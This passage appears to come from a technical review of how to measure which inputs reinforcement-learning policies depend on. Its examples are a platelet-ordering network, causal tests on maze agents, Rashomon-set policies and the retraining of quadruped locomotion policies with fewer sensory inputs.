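In a separate paper from the one on bridges, *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) studied a network that orders platelets for a blood bank, again using COOL-MC. Platelets expire within about five days, so ordering too many wastes them and ordering too few leaves patients without them. The inputs include the day of the week, pending orders, and the number of units with one, two, three, four or five days of shelf life left. Gross calculated the probability of running out of stock, and of filling the storage, within 200 steps. The probabilities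 in the table are calculated from the relative changes that Gross reports.

| Feature removed | Probability of running out (%) | Probability of full storage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 1.05 |
| Units with five days left | 33 | 1.02 |
| Units with four days left | 29 | 1.28 |
| Units with two days left | 2.0 to 2.9 | 1.18 |
| Units with one day left | 2.0 to 2.9 | 1.44 |
| Pending orders | 2.9 | 1.05 |

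The ranking of features depends on which outcome the analyst measures. The freshest units matter most for the risk of running out, but they hardly affect the risk of full storage, which depends most on the oldest units. Removing some features even reduced the risk of running out, which was possible because the network was far from optimal. The best policy has almost no risk of either outcome.

Pending orders had no effect, and Gross suggests that the network infers enough from the current stock. The model's timing is a simpler explanation. Each order arrives before the next decision and joins the stock with five days left, so the pending-orders feature gives the network no extra information when it chooses the next order.

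The large effect of the freshest units is harder to explain. Setting that feature to zero makes the fresh stock look empty, which should lead to larger orders and fewer shortages. But the model forbids orders that would exceed storage capacity. In the bridge study, the simulator replaces a forbidden action with the first permitted one. If the platelet model does the same, an oversized order becomes no order, and part of the effect would come from this rule rather than from the missing information.

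Large changes in the action can also leave the outcome almost unchanged. Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, which affected 11.8 percent of the states that the system can reach. The probability of running out of stock fell only from 2.9 to 2.87 percent. Gross infers that the network places these orders when there is plenty of stock. The 11.8 percent counts every reachable state equally, so some of the affected states may also be rarely visited.

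### Changing the environment instead of the inputs

Removing an input can create combinations of inputs that the environment would never produce. Changing the environment instead can avoid many of these, because all later observations then reflect the change. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* to separate what an agent responds to from what is only correlated with reward.

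In one experiment, an agent walks through a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor and a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type indicated which side the pill was on, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side. Déletang and colleagues then moved the pill or changed the floor at random, and used 1,000 runs to estimate how often each agent went left.

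| Situation | Agent A goes left (%) | Agent B goes left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, with the usual floor | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Experimenters put the pill on the left, whatever the floor | 53.6 | 99.6 |
| Experimenters choose the floor that usually goes with left, wherever the pill is | 99.6 | 51.5 |

In ordinary mazes, nobody could tell the agents apart, because both almost always reached the pill. When the experimenters moved the pill, agent B followed it, but agent A kept following the floor and found the pill only about half the time, when the floor happened to match the pill's position. In logs of agent A's successful runs, the pill's position would correlate almost perfectly with the agent's choice, although the pill had little influence on that choice.

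Moving the pill showed that agent A did not follow it, but finding out what the agent followed instead required a guess about the floor and a second experiment. Déletang and colleagues point out that identifying such a factor can be much harder than discovering the problem.

Another of their mazes shows how a feature can affect the outcome through the agent's earlier actions. A cue at the start of a wide corridor indicates which way to turn at the end, but the agent can see only the squares next to it. An agent without internal memory still turned the right way at least 97 percent of the time. It kept to the side of the corridor that the cue indicated, so its position stored the information.

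When the experimenters pushed the agent without internal memory to the opposite wall, it turned correctly in 10.7 percent of runs with one cue and 0.4 percent with the other. An agent with internal memory still turned correctly in 99.6 percent of runs. The cue is out of sight by the time the agent without memory reaches the turn, so testing only that decision would show no influence from the cue. Changing the cue at the start and letting the agent walk the whole corridor would reveal the influence.

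### What a network uses and what a task needs

Suppose a room has two thermometers that always agree, and a trained heating policy reads only the first. Shifting the first reading changes the action, and removing it ruins the temperature control. Shifting or removing the second has no effect. But an engineer could train an equally good policy that reads only the second, so the task doesn't need the first thermometer, even though this network does. Different tests therefore answer different questions:

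| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does this network use the feature now? | Shift the feature at one input, keep the weights fixed, and compare the actions |
| Does this network need the feature to perform well? | Shift, shuffle or remove the feature throughout a run, keep the weights fixed, and compare the outcomes |
| Would any good policy for the task need the feature? | Train new policies without the feature, or calculate the best outcome that any policy without it could achieve |

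A network can perform well without some of the features it uses. Dethise and colleagues found that Pensieve's video quality stayed close to normal with only three features intact.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) makes similar distinctions for prediction models. Model reliance is how much one model's error grows when random values replace a feature. Algorithm reliance compares models trained with and without the feature. Model class reliance is the range of reliance among all models that predict well. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) counts a model as good if its error is within a chosen factor of a benchmark model's error. If the lowest reliance among the good models is high, all of them rely heavily on the feature. For control policies, an analyst could use the same definitions with the outcome in place of the prediction error.

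In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to copy the same optimal policy, each from different random starting weights. They used COOL-MC to find networks that produced the same Markov chain, and so visited the same states and took the same actions. Ranking the features by average gradient still gave different orders for some of these networks.

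This is possible because the networks only need to give the same action the highest score in the states they visit. Their scores can otherwise differ, and so can their actions on other inputs. Gross and colleagues found that combining several such networks could make the policy more robust to changes in the environment than using one alone. A feature ranking from a single network is therefore weak evidence about which features the task requires, even if that network is optimal.

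### Retraining with fewer inputs

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) ranked features and then trained new policies without some of them. They used a simulated four-legged robot with nine kinds of sensory feedback, 64 numbers in all, and studied three skills: getting up after a fall, trotting and bounding.

Yu and colleagues ranked the feedback inputs by integrated gradients. For each input, this method averages the slope of an action along a straight line from an all-zero input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the input's value. They added up the absolute results over all actions, subtracted the overall average and set negative scores to zero, so an input with a weak but steady influence can score zero. Joint positions, body orientation, forward and sideways velocity, and turning velocity scored highest,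 with about 80 percent of the total.

Yu and colleagues then trained new policies using only these inputs, or some of them. The table gives the new policies' performance relative to policies with all nine kinds of feedback, averaged over five measures such as speed, body height and joint torque.

| Skill | Feedback kept | Performance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Joint positions, body orientation | 94.7 |
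| Trotting | Joint positions, body orientation, linear velocity | 99.1 |
| Bounding | Joint positions, body orientation, linear velocity, turning velocity | 93.7 |

Yu and colleagues also trained policies on only the five low-ranked kinds of input: body position, joint velocities, joint torques, foot positions and foot contact. These policies reached only 11.7 percent of the usual forward speed when trotting and 5.9 percent when bounding. The ranking therefore separated a set of inputs sufficient for these two gaits from an insufficient set. The four top-ranked kinds were also enough to learn pacing and galloping, two gaits the researchers had not used to make the ranking.

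For getting up, however, a policy with only the low-ranked feedback performed about as well as one with all nine kinds, although training succeeded much less often. Joint positions and body orientation therefore made this skill easier to learn but were not necessary for it, even though they ranked at the top.

A difference in training weakens the comparison with the full policies. Yu and colleagues started the reduced policies' training episodes from poses they had chosen for each skill, but started the full policies' episodes from random poses. The chosen poses may have partly compensated for the missing inputs. Training both kinds of policy from the same poses would remove this doubt.

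Some inputs are also unnecessary only because other inputs carry the same information. Foot positions can be computed from the joint positions and the orientation of the body, so a policy that receives those two can work without foot positions. The trotting and bounding policies also received a clock signal for the rhythm of the gait, which Yu and colleagues left out of the main ranking. When they included the clock signal, it had more influence than any kind of feedback, with 28 percent of the total influence for trotting and 38 percent for bounding. The signal correlates with foot contact, which may be one reason foot contact ranked low. A robot without the clock, or on soft or slippery ground, might need to sense foot contact.

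A successful policy retrained without a feature shows that the task can be done without it, at least to that level of performance. Failure is much weaker evidence that the feature is needed, because training may have missed a good policy that exists. When a model checker can calculate the best possible outcome, success can be conclusive. In the sepsis model, for example, no policy can exceed a survival probability of 87.51 percent. If a network trained without the previous fluid dose also reached that figure, the dose would not be needed for the best survival in that model.
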